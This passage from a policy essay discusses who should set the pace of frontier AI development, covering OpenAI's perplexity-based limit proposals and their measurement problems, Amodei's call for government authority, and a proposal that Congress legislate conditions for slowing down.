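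Frazier's council would have a similar weakness, because experts from government and industry would write its training materials, and laboratories could draft many of the candidates. The council also wouldn't decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. An assembly is better suited to questions of value, such as how much risk people would accept for faster medical research, than to judging a test of hacking ability.

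### Who should decide the pace of development?

OpenAI's June blueprint calls for democratic decisions about the pace of AI development but includes no procedure for making them. CAISI would inform policymakers about the speed of development, but nobody would have the power to slow it. By early December, OpenAI had published essays on pacing, the next subject in its series, but no legislative plan comparable to its first two blueprints.

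OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the first essay on 22 November. He proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not say what the first limit should be. Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

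OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of 1 in 2 has a perplexity of 2, so a lower score is better. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

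This illustrates Khan's point about measurement. Computer code is more predictable than a novel, so two companies can compare scores only if they test on the same text. According to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they were measured on the company's internal code.

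An agreement among companies would also leave the decision with companies, which OpenAI said in June it did not want. Such an agreement may be hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree.

Amodei would give government more power. His November principles include risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. But he rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, replied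 that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

Independent experts disagree with Amodei about how much a slowdown would help China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable. Lifland and colleagues wrote their proposals in about a week and call them tentative. Their independence from industry makes their advice more trustworthy, but they have no better claim to decide than Amodei does, because nobody elected them either.

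The evidence on China and on monitoring is a matter for experts, but how much risk to accept for faster progress is a political choice. Congress could make that choice by passing a law that sets the conditions for a slowdown, names an official to apply them and requires that official to publish the reasons for each decision. CAISI would then need its own measure of capability, tested on text that no developer had seen. Pachocki thinks AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, which leaves the new Congress little time to decide before companies do so by default.
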